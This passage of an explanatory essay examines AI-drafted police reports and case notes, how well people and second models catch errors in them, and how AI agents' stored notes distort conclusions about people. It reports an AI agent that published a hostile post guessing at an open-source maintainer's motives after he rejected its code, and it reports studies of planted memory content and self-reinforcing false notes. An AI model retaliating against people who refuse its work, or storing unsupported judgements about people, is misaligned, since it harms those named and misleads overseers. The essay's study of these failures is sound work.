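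That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because an officer who rewrites her own paragraph wrote both versions, and the first mostly shows her writing habits. When Draft One writes the first version, comparing it with the signed report is the only way to learn what she changed. An officer accused of a false statement could blame the software, and EFF points out that this is hard to disprove without the draft.

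When the governor signed SB 524 in October 2025, EFF wrote that police departments would need Axon to change Draft One to comply, unless officers saved the drafts themselves or stopped using it. The state's public defenders were wrong about drafts when they argued, while the bill was before the legislature, that Draft One already had everything the bill required and that agencies would only need to adjust their settings. Their argument appears in the California Legislature's *SB 524* (2025), an analysis for Assembly members.

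Axon has since changed Draft One. The *Draft One User Guide* (2026), revised in May, describes a setting that keeps the original draft. The setting is off by default and available only in the United States. The guide also describes new log entries for when someone generates, downloads or deletes a draft. Departments can now get a report of how much their officers use the tool, which EFF had found no way to do. The guide still refers to the setting's December 2025 release as a future event, so it is better evidence of the design than of what departments have switched on.

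The software keeps the draft as the officer first saw it, but not her later edits. An auditor can compare that draft with the signed report, so the missing edit history matters less than the missing record of what officers add before the draft is written. They can type or dictate extra details for Draft One to work into its narrative. The guide describes these details as a memo "for your eyes only", and the system doesn't store them. It logs only that the officer provided some.

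Suppose a signed report contains the phrase "he became aggressive". If the phrase isn't in the saved draft, the officer added it later. Otherwise, either the model inferred it from the transcript or the officer typed it in before the draft was generated, and the draft can't show which. California's law defines a first draft as one "produced solely by artificial intelligence", but with this tool some of the content may come from the officer. She can also generate a draft without a recording, in which case every specific detail either comes from her missing notes or has no source.

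The officer's notes would be worth keeping because they may be the only record of what she remembered of the incident before she read the model's version. Officers would probably write more guardedly if they knew a defence lawyer might read their notes, but the same is true of police notebooks.

The logs also have limits. In *Concerns about AI-written police reports spur states to regulate the emerging practice*, Ferguson describes police chiefs who didn't know which reports AI had drafted, because officers had pasted the text into reports they presented as their own. He writes that this bypassed the audit trails. Axon says its system logs every request for a draft. These accounts can both be true, because the log is in Axon's system and the report may be in another company's. A chief can then learn that an officer generated a draft on Tuesday, but not which of the officer's reports contains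 it.

Ferguson also asks whether the defence will get the logs. A saved draft does little for a defendant who never sees it, and he notes that more than 95% of American criminal cases end in plea bargains. SB 524 doesn't require police to tell a suspect that a first draft exists. According to Resch's *Generative Suspicion*, a guide for defence lawyers, a model law from the Policing Project at New York University would require police to tell both the prosecutor and the person under investigation that they had used AI.

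### What a label does for the person in the report

A label lets staff find the reports that AI helped write. When EFF asked the Palm Beach County sheriff's office in Florida for reports written with Axon's Draft One, staff searched for the product's name in the disclosure and found more than 3,000 from about four months. Police in Lafayette, whose reports had no label, couldn't produce a list. If Axon discovered that one version of its software had been dropping the word "no", Palm Beach could pull the affected reports and check them.

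For someone reading a single report, the label is much less useful. California's sentence is the same whether the software wrote one clause or the whole narrative, so the reader can't tell which words to doubt. The warning above Mr Carr's draft had the same weakness. If most officers use these tools, most reports will soon carry the label, and it will do little to distinguish one from another.

An Arizona case shows what can happen when someone takes the label seriously. ABC15's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* reports that Daniel Fenzel, a court commissioner in Maricopa County, had to decide whether there was enough reason to hold a man arrested for drink-driving. A note on the trooper's statement said that an AI product called Truleo had helped with it and claimed that every fact came from the trooper's own account, but that account wasn't attached. Fenzel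 wrote that he was "unable to meaningfully weigh" whether AI had written the allegations, and released the man.

In the other case, police in Gilbert had used Draft One and included Axon's standard acknowledgement. Fenzel found enough evidence for the minor charges but gave it limited weight because he didn't know how much the AI had contributed. He rejected the most serious charge because, according to the narrative, the suspect had made no specific threats and had not moved towards the alleged victim.

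Disclosure protected the man in the first case in that he went home, but it would have done so whether or not he was drunk, because the label cast doubt on the whole statement and gave the commissioner no way to check any part of it. California's main police association had warned that a label would make a report seem less reliable even if the officer had used AI only to correct grammar. The law's definition probably excludes grammar checkers, but the association was right that a label can discredit accurate sentences along with inaccurate ones.

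The remedy is more detail, since Fenzel asked for the officer's original account and some indication of what the AI had added. A mark beside each sentence could show whether it came from the recording, the officer's notes or a later edit. A court could then set aside "he became aggressive" and still rely on the breath test.

Police reports were full of copied boilerplate long before AI, often with only the names and dates changed, as Mary Fan points out in her review of Ferguson's article for Jotwell, an online law journal. An officer who pastes "I detected a strong odour of alcohol" into every drink-driving report may not have smelled any. Sentence-level marks would be just as useful for stock phrases like this as for AI-written text.

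Naming the program, as California requires, also lets a reader see which company's product wrote the text. Stanley (2026), in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, points out that Axon sells both Tasers and the software that drafts reports of their use, so it has an interest in how those reports read. He doubts that any company is slanting its drafts yet. But he cites a training slide in which Vigilant, a maker of number plate readers, recommended that police leave its equipment out of reports where they could. Motorola later bought Vigilant and now sells an AI report writer. If a model left a Taser out of its draft, the saved draft would look complete, and only someone who compared it with the recording would notice the omission.

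### The cost of keeping drafts

Storing the text costs almost nothing, since Draft One's longest option produces 600 to 800 words, or a few kilobytes. Legislative staff in California thought the whole law might cost more than $150,000 across about 600 agencies, or more than $250 each. The police association expected a heavier burden from training and record-keeping. It also feared that an officer who accidentally lost a draft could be accused of hiding it, which is a good reason to have the software save drafts automatically.

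Privacy is a harder problem. Suppose Ross's council adopts a rule like California's. She removes "Mr Carr expressed suicidal ideation" before filing, so the entry is accurate, but the sentence stays in the saved draft. A colleague whose search tool covers drafts could find it and put it in a referral. A deleted sentence that called someone violent could be worse for him in a custody dispute, because the other side's lawyer might ask for it. Under California's law, a draft is not an officer's statement, which should limit how lawyers use it in court but won't stop anyone else from believing it.

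It is probably best to keep the draft but store it separately from the record. Ordinary searches shouldn't reach it, but the person it describes should be able to ask for it. Ross could also mark the sentence "removed, not supported by the recording", so that anyone who finds it sees the correction first. The marked drafts would also give the council a count of how often its tool makes this mistake, which it now lacks.

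The council should delete the draft when it deletes the entry. Axon's guide shows how easily a draft can outlast its report. If a department uses Axon's records system and expunges a report, the software deletes the draft as well. But many departments paste the text into another company's system. For those departments, Axon deletes drafts only along with the footage, and it advises any that keep reports longer than footage to keep every draft indefinitely. A court could order such a department to expunge a man's arrest report, and the AI's first version might remain on Axon's servers.

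If a department using Axon's records system redacts a narrative to seal part of an incident, the software deletes the whole original draft unless somebody has already downloaded it. A woman who had one paragraph of her report sealed could lose the only evidence that the software, not the officer, wrote the paragraph that remains.

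## Checking a draft before it is filed

Helen Ross could correct the note about Mr Carr only because she noticed that one of its five sentences was wrong. Most organisations rely on the reviewer to notice errors, and ask for a signature as proof. For example, police officers who use Draft One sign an acknowledgement that they have reviewed the report and made the edits needed to match their recollection, according to EFF (2025). Ontario's approved medical scribes were not required to include such an acknowledgement for doctors.

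A signature protects the person in the record only if the signer read the draft and could recognise what was wrong with it. *From authoring to editing*, a paper about trainee doctors who use AI scribes, notes that most published studies of these tools measured time and workload, so the evidence doesn't show whether doctors read the drafts or can recognise the errors in them. Better evidence comes from experiments in which the researchers knew where the errors were.

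### What happens when people check a machine

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students did a simplified version of a pilot's job. They followed a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge went into the red or they passed a marked point. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and which button to press. The researchers warned this group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map never were.

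The aid gave no alert for six of the 100 events. Students without an aid responded to 97% of those six. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of them on average, so they responded to about 59%. (Skitka's discussion gives 65%, which doesn't fit that average.) On six other occasions the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it about four times out of six. Students who felt most strongly that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the instruments made more errors of both kinds.

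Aviation Today (2000), a trade magazine, treated these results as cause for alarm about cockpit design. But across all 100 events, students with the aid gave about 89 correct responses, compared with 84 for those without it. A note-taking tool could similarly improve a council's notes on average and still make staff more likely to miss its mistakes.

Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. The radiologists first saw ten correct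 suggestions, which made the product look good, and then 40 more, of which 12 were wrong. The review warns against applying the percentages directly to practice.

In an experiment closer to checking a case note, Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care doctors to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, in Medical Economics, lists the four. One draft misspelt a medicine and another gave outdated vaccine advice. A third missed signs of a possible blood clot, and the last treated a dangerous complication of diabetes in a child as a stomach bug.

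PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* found that 20 doctors missed, on average, two thirds of the faulty drafts. Each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 doctors, and one doctor corrected all four. Afterwards, 90% said they found the drafts trustworthy. The two-thirds figure is rough because it comes from only 20 doctors and four errors. All the doctors worked from drafts, so the study can't show how often they would have made similar mistakes in replies they wrote themselves.

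A supervisor's approval adds less protection than the supervisor's rank might suggest. In 2026, Adams et al. gave 80 police reports from a randomised trial to 92 supervisors ranked sergeant or above, who had been approving reports for almost 22 years on average. Officers had written 20 of the reports with the AI tool Draft One, according to the ACLU, an American civil liberties group that opposes such tools. The supervisors didn't know which ones, and they guessed no better than chance.

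Across 354 evaluations, the supervisors rated the AI-assisted reports lower for accuracy, by enough to move a typical report from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. They also rated these reports as less complete, which was fair because the tool works only from a transcript. Yet they approved the same share of both kinds, about 22%. A rate that low means they weren't rubber-stamping, but their doubts about the AI-assisted reports didn't lead them to turn down any more of those.

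The study measured how accurate the reports seemed to experienced readers, but did not compare them with the recordings. The AI-assisted reports may have contained more errors, or they may just have sounded less like a police officer. The evidence for their lower accuracy rating is moderate. Accuracy was one of six qualities tested, and six separate tests have up to a one in four chance of showing at least one difference this clear by luck. All six estimates were less favorable to the AI-assisted reports, but the same people scored all six, so the results are not independent. The approval rates were equal, which makes it hard to accept the ACLU's conclusion that the technology doesn't fool experienced managers.

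Asking people to be careful doesn't seem to achieve much either. In a later experiment by Skitka's group with 144 students, half saw the word "Verify" added to every instruction from the aid, and some worked in pairs. Neither change reduced either kind of error. The warning above Mr Carr's draft, that AI may make mistakes, is much like the word "Verify". Lessons about automation bias cut the number of wrong instructions that students obeyed from 3.84 out of six to 2.59. But the lessons made no difference to how often students missed events that the aid failed to announce, as Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also report in the published version.

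### Checking one note

Before she opens the draft, Ross should sit in her car for two minutes and write down what she remembers: the mould, the four phone calls, what Mr Carr said about not going on, how he looked when he said it, and that she never asked about suicide. Once she has read a fluent account of the visit, she will find it harder to separate what she remembers from what she has just read.

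In RTI International's podcast *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports*, Ian Adams, one of the researchers behind the supervisors' study, recommends a similar routine for police. Officers would start with an outline, rough notes or a dictated account, let the model turn it into prose, and then edit every sentence. He argues that people remember less of an event when they review a text about it than when they write one. Christian Quinn, a former deputy police chief, worries about an officer in a murder trial who can say only that the AI wrote the report and he signed it. Their advice rests on general research about memory and on their experience, not on a test of this routine. Ross should depart from the routine in one respect and keep her recollection out of the tool. Otherwise the draft will agree with her recollection, and she can no longer use one to check the other.

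She then marks every conclusion in the draft, in this case the sentences about suicidal ideation and wellbeing. For each, she plays the recording from about half a minute before the relevant words to half a minute after. If she starts from "expressed suicidal ideation" and looks for support, she will find "I can't go on like this" and may stop there. She is much less likely to arrive at a clinical term if she listens to the minute first and asks herself what she would have written. For reported statements, she mainly needs to check who was speaking and whether the draft left out a "no".

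Omissions are harder to find. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on AI-drafted legal documents, argues that the only way to find them is to redo the work, because nothing in the draft points to what is absent. This is true for Ross's manager, who wasn't at the visit, but too pessimistic for Ross, who can compare the draft with her own two-minute note. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that the doctors in the message study caught between a quarter and a third of omissions, and about the same share of factual errors. They had the patient's message in front of them, and it was short enough to reread.

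Ross could also keep a brief list of things that would change what the next visitor does, such as whether the person visited refused anything, said he was afraid of someone, or has stopped taking a medicine. For a court report about a child, somebody should listen to the whole recording, though this may use up all the time the tool saved.

If Ross can't trace a sentence to the recording, a document or her own memory, she should delete it, however likely it seems. For example, if the draft says Mr Carr became tearful and she remembers that he did, she can record it as something she saw; otherwise she should delete it. If the unsupported sentence is about danger, she should replace it with his actual words, so that the possible warning stays in the record. Softening the sentence to "may have expressed some suicidal ideation" would keep the unsupported claim and make it harder to refute.

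A few conclusions are serious enough to need a second reader, such as those that could affect whether someone keeps his home, his children or his liberty. Ross sends a colleague the relevant part of the recording and asks what he would record about risk. She doesn't tell him what the draft said or whether she kept it. If she wrote "Looks fine to me, can you check?", he would have to disagree with both the software and a colleague to object. Once he has written his answer, they compare answers. If they disagree, they should ask Mr Carr. Where suicide is a possibility, Ross should ring him straight away rather than wait for a second opinion.

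The experiment with pairs of students raises doubts about second readers. But those students shared a screen, and one student in each pair also had to work through 75 multiplication problems. A colleague who works alone from the recording is in a better position, though the experiment didn't test this.

### Planted errors

An organisation can test whether staff read their drafts by putting errors in them. Axon's Draft One, for example, can insert obvious errors. If a draft report on a shoplifting arrest says the suspect left on a camel, an officer who skims it will probably notice the camel and remove it. She may still miss a plausible error, such as the draft saying the suspect pushed the shop assistant when the assistant said "he didn't push me". Inserting absurd errors therefore tests whether someone looked at the page, but it is a poor test of whether they would catch plausible errors,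 which are more likely to be filed.

Mother Jones obtained records showing that six of the seven police departments that answered its requests had turned off the features that made officers review drafts. The seventh, South Jordan in Utah, required officers to make a minimum number of changes, but the software let them bypass the requirement. A police chief could have a good reason to turn off the feature that plants errors in drafts, since an officer who missed one might swear to a falsehood that the software had inserted.

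The requirement to make a minimum number of changes is also weak because trivial edits, such as changing "vehicle" to "car", count toward it even if the errors remain. In the message study, at least 65% of the doctors missed each error, but no more than 45% sent any of the faulty replies unedited. So for each error, at least four doctors out of 20 edited the reply but left the error in.

A more useful test would use plausible errors and keep them out of real people's files. A council could record acted visits, have the tool draft notes from the recordings, and plant errors in some of the drafts. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), which tests AI models on scientific papers, uses a design that would also suit records about people. It planted blatant, clear and subtle errors, and spread them over several copies of each paper so that no copy contained many. In a case note, a blatant error might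 be the wrong client's name, a clear one a missing "no", and a subtle one "low mood" where the client said he was fed up.

The same researchers also included a clean copy of every paper, to count false alarms. This matters because a social worker who objected to every sentence would catch all the planted errors, but her colleagues would soon stop listening to her. The council should also keep errors fairly rare in the test, because staff will be more alert than usual if half the drafts contain one. In the message study, more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty, and the researchers still thought that the run of sound drafts might have made the doctors less alert.

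Such a test gives only a rough figure unless it includes many planted errors. If a team catches 12 of 20, its score is 60%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. That is enough to show a manager that reviewers miss many errors when they sign off, but too imprecise for ranking her staff. If she uses the scores in their appraisals, they will put their effort into finding the planted errors.

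### A second model as checker

A second language model can check every draft cheaply and without fatigue. In studies from 2026, models caught between 12% and 100% of planted errors. Much of that variation probably comes from what the researchers gave the models to check against and how firmly they told them to check.

The lowest figure comes from *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026). Alharbi put 145 errors into 55 papers submitted to a machine learning conference and asked two models to review each paper. The models caught 12.1% of the errors, and 22.2% when instructed to compare the claims with the results. Both models are now old. They were also writing complete reviews with scores, and the evidence against each error was somewhere in a long paper.

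Models do far better when they are given one answer and the evidence to check it against. In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) secretly changed a fact in some source passages, such as changing a 48% rise in basketball attendance to 35%. Three models answered questions from the altered passages, then checked every answer, including their own, against the originals. Depending on which model answered and which checked, they caught 78% to 91% of the answers that used the false fact.

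*Counting the Bandages* (2026) had a model check drafts that might contain one wrong financial figure, and limited how many figures it could look up. The model caught a third of the errors with one lookup and all of them with nine. When it could choose how much to check, it nearly always checked either everything or nothing, depending on the costs the researchers described to it. So a council should instruct the checker to go through every sentence, rather than let it choose how much to check.

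Selvam and Ghosh found no clear sign that models overlook their own mistakes. Models caught errors in their own answers about as often as in other models' answers. But in their experiment the answering model went wrong because it had false evidence, and the checker had the true evidence. The tool that wrote Mr Carr's note had the right words and misread them. Another copy of the same model may well misread them in the same way, which the experiment didn't test. The errors in the experiment also contradicted the source, whereas nothing on the recording of the visit contradicts "expressed suicidal ideation".

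Checking a draft with several different models should catch more errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30, but together the systems caught 93, because each found some that others missed. Litvak did not count false alarms, which also add up when systems are combined. Suppose several checkers catch 40 of the 50 faulty drafts in a batch of 1,000, but also flag one in ten of the 950 sound ones. Staff would get 135 warnings, 95 of them wrong. After a few weeks, staff would probably dismiss the warnings without reading them.

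All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* found the same weakness in models that checked AI-written clinical notes. The models could judge whether a statement had support but were poor at noticing omissions. The researchers tried five kinds of remedy, including rewording the instructions and taking several votes, and none made the models reliable enough to use on a single note. Other remedies may work, but for now it seems sensible to let a model look for the support behind each sentence and have Ross use the time this saves her to look for what the draft left out.

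The checker should not be able to change the draft by itself. In *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, Ali (2026) had small models review proposals attributed to another model, such as a choice among seven policies. When the reviewer could overrule freely, it replaced 85 of 96 correct policy choices with worse ones, and both models tested did this. Ali then allowed a change only if the reviewer produced evidence of a broken rule that a program could verify, and all the correct choices were kept. But the restriction also blocked many real improvements in a second set of tasks. These were puzzles with one right answer, so they are only indirect evidence about case notes.

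Under a similar rule at Ross's council, the checker would quote the passage that supports each sentence, ordinary software would confirm that the passage is in the transcript, and only Ross would make changes. She would still have to decide whether "I can't go on like this" supports sentence 4.

If the checker marks doubtful sentences in yellow, she may read those closely and the others hardly at all, just as the students relied on their aid to alert them to events. It would be better to show her the warnings only after she has finished her own check.

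### How many errors get through

Suppose a council's tool produces 1,000 drafts and 50 contain a serious error. A social worker who signs four drafts a week would get one with a serious error about every five weeks, which is rare enough that she could lose the habit of checking.

| Who checks | Serious errors caught | Serious errors filed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 50 |
| One reviewer, who catches 60% | 30 | 20 |
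| A second reader too, who catches 60% of what the first missed | 42 | 8 |
| A second reader too, who catches 20% of what the first missed | 34 | 16 |

A catch rate of 60% may be too optimistic. A single reviewer with the same catch rate as the doctors in the message study would miss about 33 of the 50.

Suppose a council has 1,000 drafts containing 50 errors, and two readers who each catch 60% of errors check every draft. The first reader leaves 20 errors. The second would reduce these to eight if he were as likely to catch an error the first missed as any other, but this is rarely the case. The first reader catches obvious errors, such as a wrong name, and the errors left are mostly plausible ones that the second reader finds hard to spot for the same reasons. If he catches only a fifth of them, the 1,000 extra readings the council paid for remove four errors and leave 16.

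Hiding the first reader's verdict removes one reason for both readers to make the same mistakes, but it doesn't make a subtle error easier to see. Giving the second reader different evidence should help more. He might listen to the recording while the first reader works from her memory of the visit. Few councils could afford to have someone listen to recordings of 1,000 visits, which is another reason to save second readings for the most serious conclusions.

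### Sampling what has been filed

A council can learn its own figures only by comparing some filed entries with their recordings. In the example, one reviewer leaves 20 serious errors in 1,000 entries, a rate of 2%. At that rate, an entry picked at random has a 98% chance of being free of serious error, and the chance that two entries are both free of one is 0.98 × 0.98, or about 96%. This chance keeps falling as the sample grows, to just below 5% at 149 entries. A random sample of 149 therefore has about a 95% chance of including at least one serious error.

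That calculation assumes that the person checking the sample recognises every error in it. If she also catches only 60% of errors, she needs to check about 249 entries to have the same chance of finding an error. She should therefore work from the recordings, with more time per entry than the original reviewer had, and without knowing who signed each entry.

If she finds no errors in 149 entries, the council can be fairly confident that the rate of errors she can recognise is below about 2%. If she finds three, the best estimate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4% to nearly 6%. The council can use a sample of this size to check for a serious problem, but not to show that this year's rate of 2% is an improvement on last year's 3%.

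In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes over two months in 2024, and physicians rated 356 of the notes. They looked for wrongly included material, omissions, inventions and bias. They also scored each error from 0 to 5 by the harm it could do if nobody corrected it, a method worth copying. A random sample of 356 notes would have a 95% chance of including at least one example of any type of error that occurs in about 0.8% of notes.

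The sample has to be random, or staff will put forward the notes they are proud of. The council can add a second sample of entries that mention risk, violence or a diagnosis, where errors do the most harm, and report the two results separately. Whoever checks the notes must also have access to the recordings before the tool deletes them, so a council with a 30-day limit has to sample every month.

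A small charity may never check enough notes to estimate a useful rate. If it files 40 notes a month, it would need nearly four months to reach 149, even if somebody checked every note. It would do better to have a second person listen to the recording behind every serious conclusion, perhaps three or four a month, instead of estimating a rate.

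## AI agents that keep their own notes about people

An AI agent that works on a job for weeks writes notes for its own use as well as drafts for review. Often nobody reads or checks the notes until one appears in a report.

### How a note comes back

A language model keeps nothing from one session to the next, so an agent needs software that stores information and supplies it again later. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) describes how such software usually works. The software picks out what seems worth keeping from a conversation, saves it as short pieces of text, and revises them when something changes. When the next request arrives, it searches for notes that seem relevant and adds them to the model's input along with the request. The email or remark that prompted a note is often missing by then.

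Suppose Helen Ross's council has an agent that chases late repairs. Daniel Reed, in the housing team, has to book the work on Mr Carr's flat but is waiting for a contractor to give him a date. The contractor's emails show this, but the agent hasn't opened them.

| Date | What the model has to work with | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 April | Two messages asking Reed for a date, and his reply: "Bear with me, should be sorted soon" | A note: "Carr repair not booked. Reed seems to be hiding the delay." |
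| 13 April | That note, and a request to chase late repairs. It searches Reed's calendar for jobs he moved without telling the tenant, and finds two. | A second note: "Reed conceals delays: Carr and two other jobs." |
| 20 April | Both notes, and a request from Reed's manager to explain the backlog | A report: "Several delays went unreported because Reed does not disclose problems." |

The first note at least hedges with "seems", but it combines two facts, that the repair is late and that Reed gave no date, into a claim about his honesty that neither supports. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) identifies this as a general problem with agents' notes, where a combination of supported facts may itself have no support.

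A week later the model no longer has Reed's reply, only an interpretation of it. When asked to chase late repairs, it could have checked the contractor's emails. Because of the note, it looks for concealment instead and finds something that fits. Moving a job without telling the tenant is a fault, and somebody should raise it with Reed. But he moved the jobs in a calendar that the whole team can see, so he probably wasn't trying to hide them.

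The second note drops "seems" and adds new facts, so it looks like independent support for the first, although it is closer to circular corroboration. It would also remain if somebody deleted the first note. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) calls this process "reproduction", in which an error shapes what an agent does next and the agent then writes a new note influenced by that error.

By 20 April the manager has a statement about Reed's character that is based entirely on a seven-word reply she has never read. If she copies the statement into his appraisal, it becomes part of his record.

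A suspicious human assistant could do the same to Reed. People confuse what they observed with what somebody told them, and a claim from a poor source can keep influencing them after they forget where they heard it. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) applies both findings to agents. But if Reed challenged the human assistant, she might remember that his message was short and friendly, while the model has no access to the message unless the software kept it.

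### Errors that last and errors that spread

Chen and colleagues tested several memory products on long conversations between an AI assistant and 20 simulated users. The conversations contained about 15,000 facts that a good system should store, along with false remarks by the assistant that the user neither confirmed nor denied. For example, the assistant might say it remembered that a user's friends Linda and Mark had supported her, when the friends were Linda and Joseph. The table gives results for four of the products.

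| Product | Stored the facts it should have | Stored the assistant's false remarks | Updated facts correctly when they changed | Answered questions correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74% | 55% | 62% | 67% |
| Mem0 | 43% | 43% | 26% | 53% |
| Supermemory | 42% | 48% | 16% | 54% |
| Memobase | 15% | 19% | 5% | 35% |

Memobase was best at keeping out false remarks, mainly because it stored so little. MemOS stored the most and was the most likely to save something the assistant had made up. When the researchers padded the conversations with irrelevant talk, MemOS stored 71% of the false remarks. No product scored above 62% for the accuracy of all its notes. Products often missed an update because they had never stored the original fact, so the low figures for updates don't always mean that an old fact stayed on file.

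The researchers planted the false remarks to make the test hard, so real conversations should contain fewer. GPT-4o, an AI model, scored the results. The products have probably changed since 2025. But the test was easier than the council's case in one respect, because the simulated users were talking about themselves and could have corrected the assistant, while Reed isn't in the conversation when the agent writes about him.

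In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured what happens when an agent reuses its own past work. They tested three agents: one answered clinicians' questions about health records, one planned a car's path and one identified attacks on computer networks. Each agent looked up similar past tasks before starting a new one. The researchers varied which finished tasks went into each agent's memory.

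| What the agent stored | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond its starting examples | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| What an AI judge approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Only work that matched the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The first two agents performed worse when they stored everything than when they stored nothing new. The more a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output followed the stored output, whether or not that output was correct. To isolate the effect of errors, Xiong and colleagues reran the driving test with the same stored examples but replaced the agent's answers with correct ones. The agent did better immediately with the corrected memory, and when it stored everything, the gap between the two versions widened over successive tasks.

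These results are also the best argument for letting agents keep notes, because a well-chosen memory more than doubled the first agent's accuracy. But the best results depended on an answer key, and nobody has one for whether Reed was hiding a delay. In the driving task, when an AI judge replaced the answer key, the agent did worse than it did with no new notes. The experiments mostly used GPT-4o-mini, a small model that is now old.

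Errors can also take over an agent's memory without outside interference. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), an agent read from a store of records and wrote new ones based on what it read. After the first step, the agent itself wrote every false record, yet up to 99% of the records in the store were eventually false. The experiment shows that this can happen, but it can't show how often it would in an office where people occasionally correct the agent.

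*AgentCanary* (2026) tested agents on memories that contained planted malicious content, and found that most of them rarely examined stored information as carefully as new input. Claude Opus 4.6 was a clear exception, so newer models may be more careful about what they find in their notes. They may still miss a conclusion such as "Reed seems to be hiding the delay", because it looks like an ordinary note, whereas a malicious instruction stands out in a memory.

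### Checking a report against the agent's notes

If Reed's manager asks the agent to justify its report, it could show her the two notes. She may be satisfied because the report matches them. A study of scientific reviewing suggests how much this kind of check can miss.

In *ProReviewer*, Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) built an agent that reviews research papers and keeps a log as it reads. Each log entry is a claim from the paper, an open question or an observation, stored with the section it came from and a history of changes. The agent must cite log entries for every strength or weakness in its finished review. Two people checked 120 of these review points, from 30 papers, along with the 172 log entries cited for them.

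The log supported 118 of the 120 review points (98.3%). But only 87.2% of the cited entries were faithful to the paper, and only 101 review points (84.2%) passed both checks. An editor who compared the reviews with the log alone would have approved 118 points, including 17, about one in seven, that relied on something the paper didn't support.

Some of the faulty entries came from misread tables. In others, the agent recorded a result correctly but added an explanation that the paper never gave, as also happened with Reed's reply. Among updated entries, errors were concentrated in those the agent had revised repeatedly.

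The percentages come from a small model reading scientific papers, so they don't predict how often a council's agent would be wrong about its staff. The conditions were also easier than in an office, because the whole paper was available throughout and each entry cited its source. The log was still useful, since the reviews got much worse when the researchers removed it. But Reed's manager needs to read his reply as well as the agent's note about it.

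### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026 a software agent published its guesses about the motives of Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, a popular tool for drawing charts in the programming language Python. An account called crabby-rathbun, using the name MJ Rathbun, had submitted a small change to make Matplotlib faster. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, judged the submission clearly AI-generated and identified the account as running on OpenClaw, free software for agents.

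Shambaugh closed the request. As he explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the project requires a human who understands any new code. The maintainers had also set this task aside for people learning to contribute. A post of about 1,100 words then appeared on Rathbun's website. It was roughly right that he had closed the request because an AI agent had submitted it. The agent also wrote that he cared about this because the submission had "threatened him", and called his response "insecurity, plain and simple", but it had no evidence of how he felt.

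The passage about his feelings begins with "Here's what I think actually happened", which marks it as a guess. The sentences after that aren't marked as guesses, so anyone who quoted one or stored it as a note would have an unqualified statement about him.

People disagree about whether someone told the agent to do this. Shambaugh obtained activity data showing that the account was active day and night for 59 hours and published the post eight hours into that period. This is good evidence that software was running the account, since a person would have needed to sleep. It is weaker evidence about whose idea the post was, because someone could have sent an instruction during those first eight hours.

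The operator came forward anonymously about a week later and described the project as a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The operator claimed that they had neither ordered the post nor read it before publication, and that they usually answered the agent's questions with messages such as "you respond, dont ask me". Nobody has verified this account. The published statement also contains the words "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", which contradict the account as written, though the context suggests that a "not" is missing.

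Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a human was posing as an AI. These are one well-informed person's estimates. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* is more sceptical. It calls Rathbun an "alleged AI agent" and notes that much of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for agents, was clearly human.

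The role of memory is also uncertain. OpenClaw agents have a personality file that they can edit. Rathbun's file described the agent's files as its memory and included an instruction to update them, as well as the line "Don't stand down". The operator didn't know when that line was added or changed. If the agent wrote it, a note from one session may have helped cause the attack in another, but if the operator wrote it, the agent was following an instruction. A dated history of the file would probably have settled this.

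After the attack, Rathbun published a list of lessons, including "Gatekeeping is real" and "Fight back". The agent had formed a general belief about how people treat AI from one closed request, much as the council's agent treated one reply as a pattern. Shambaugh's posts don't show whether Rathbun stored these lessons or used them again. Rathbun apologised, and Shambaugh reports no further attacks.

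About a quarter of the online comments that Shambaugh saw took the agent's side. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story using quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to him. It later withdrew the article.

### Rules for an agent's notes

The council could have avoided most of Reed's trouble if the agent's first note had read like this:

> 6 April. I asked Reed twice for a date for the Carr repair. He replied, "Bear with me, should be sorted soon" (link to message). I don't know the reason for the delay, so I will ask him what he is waiting for.

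This note records events and leaves out judgements of character. The agent can write that Reed gave no date, but not that he is evasive. This makes notes longer, and the agent has to work out their significance each time, possibly reaching the same bad conclusion again. The council also loses some useful shorthand. "Mr Carr gets anxious before visits" might help a plumber, but the agent would have to write "Mr Carr asked us to ring before we come", and only if he had asked. Even a list of events can be unfair if it includes every late reply and none of the prompt ones.

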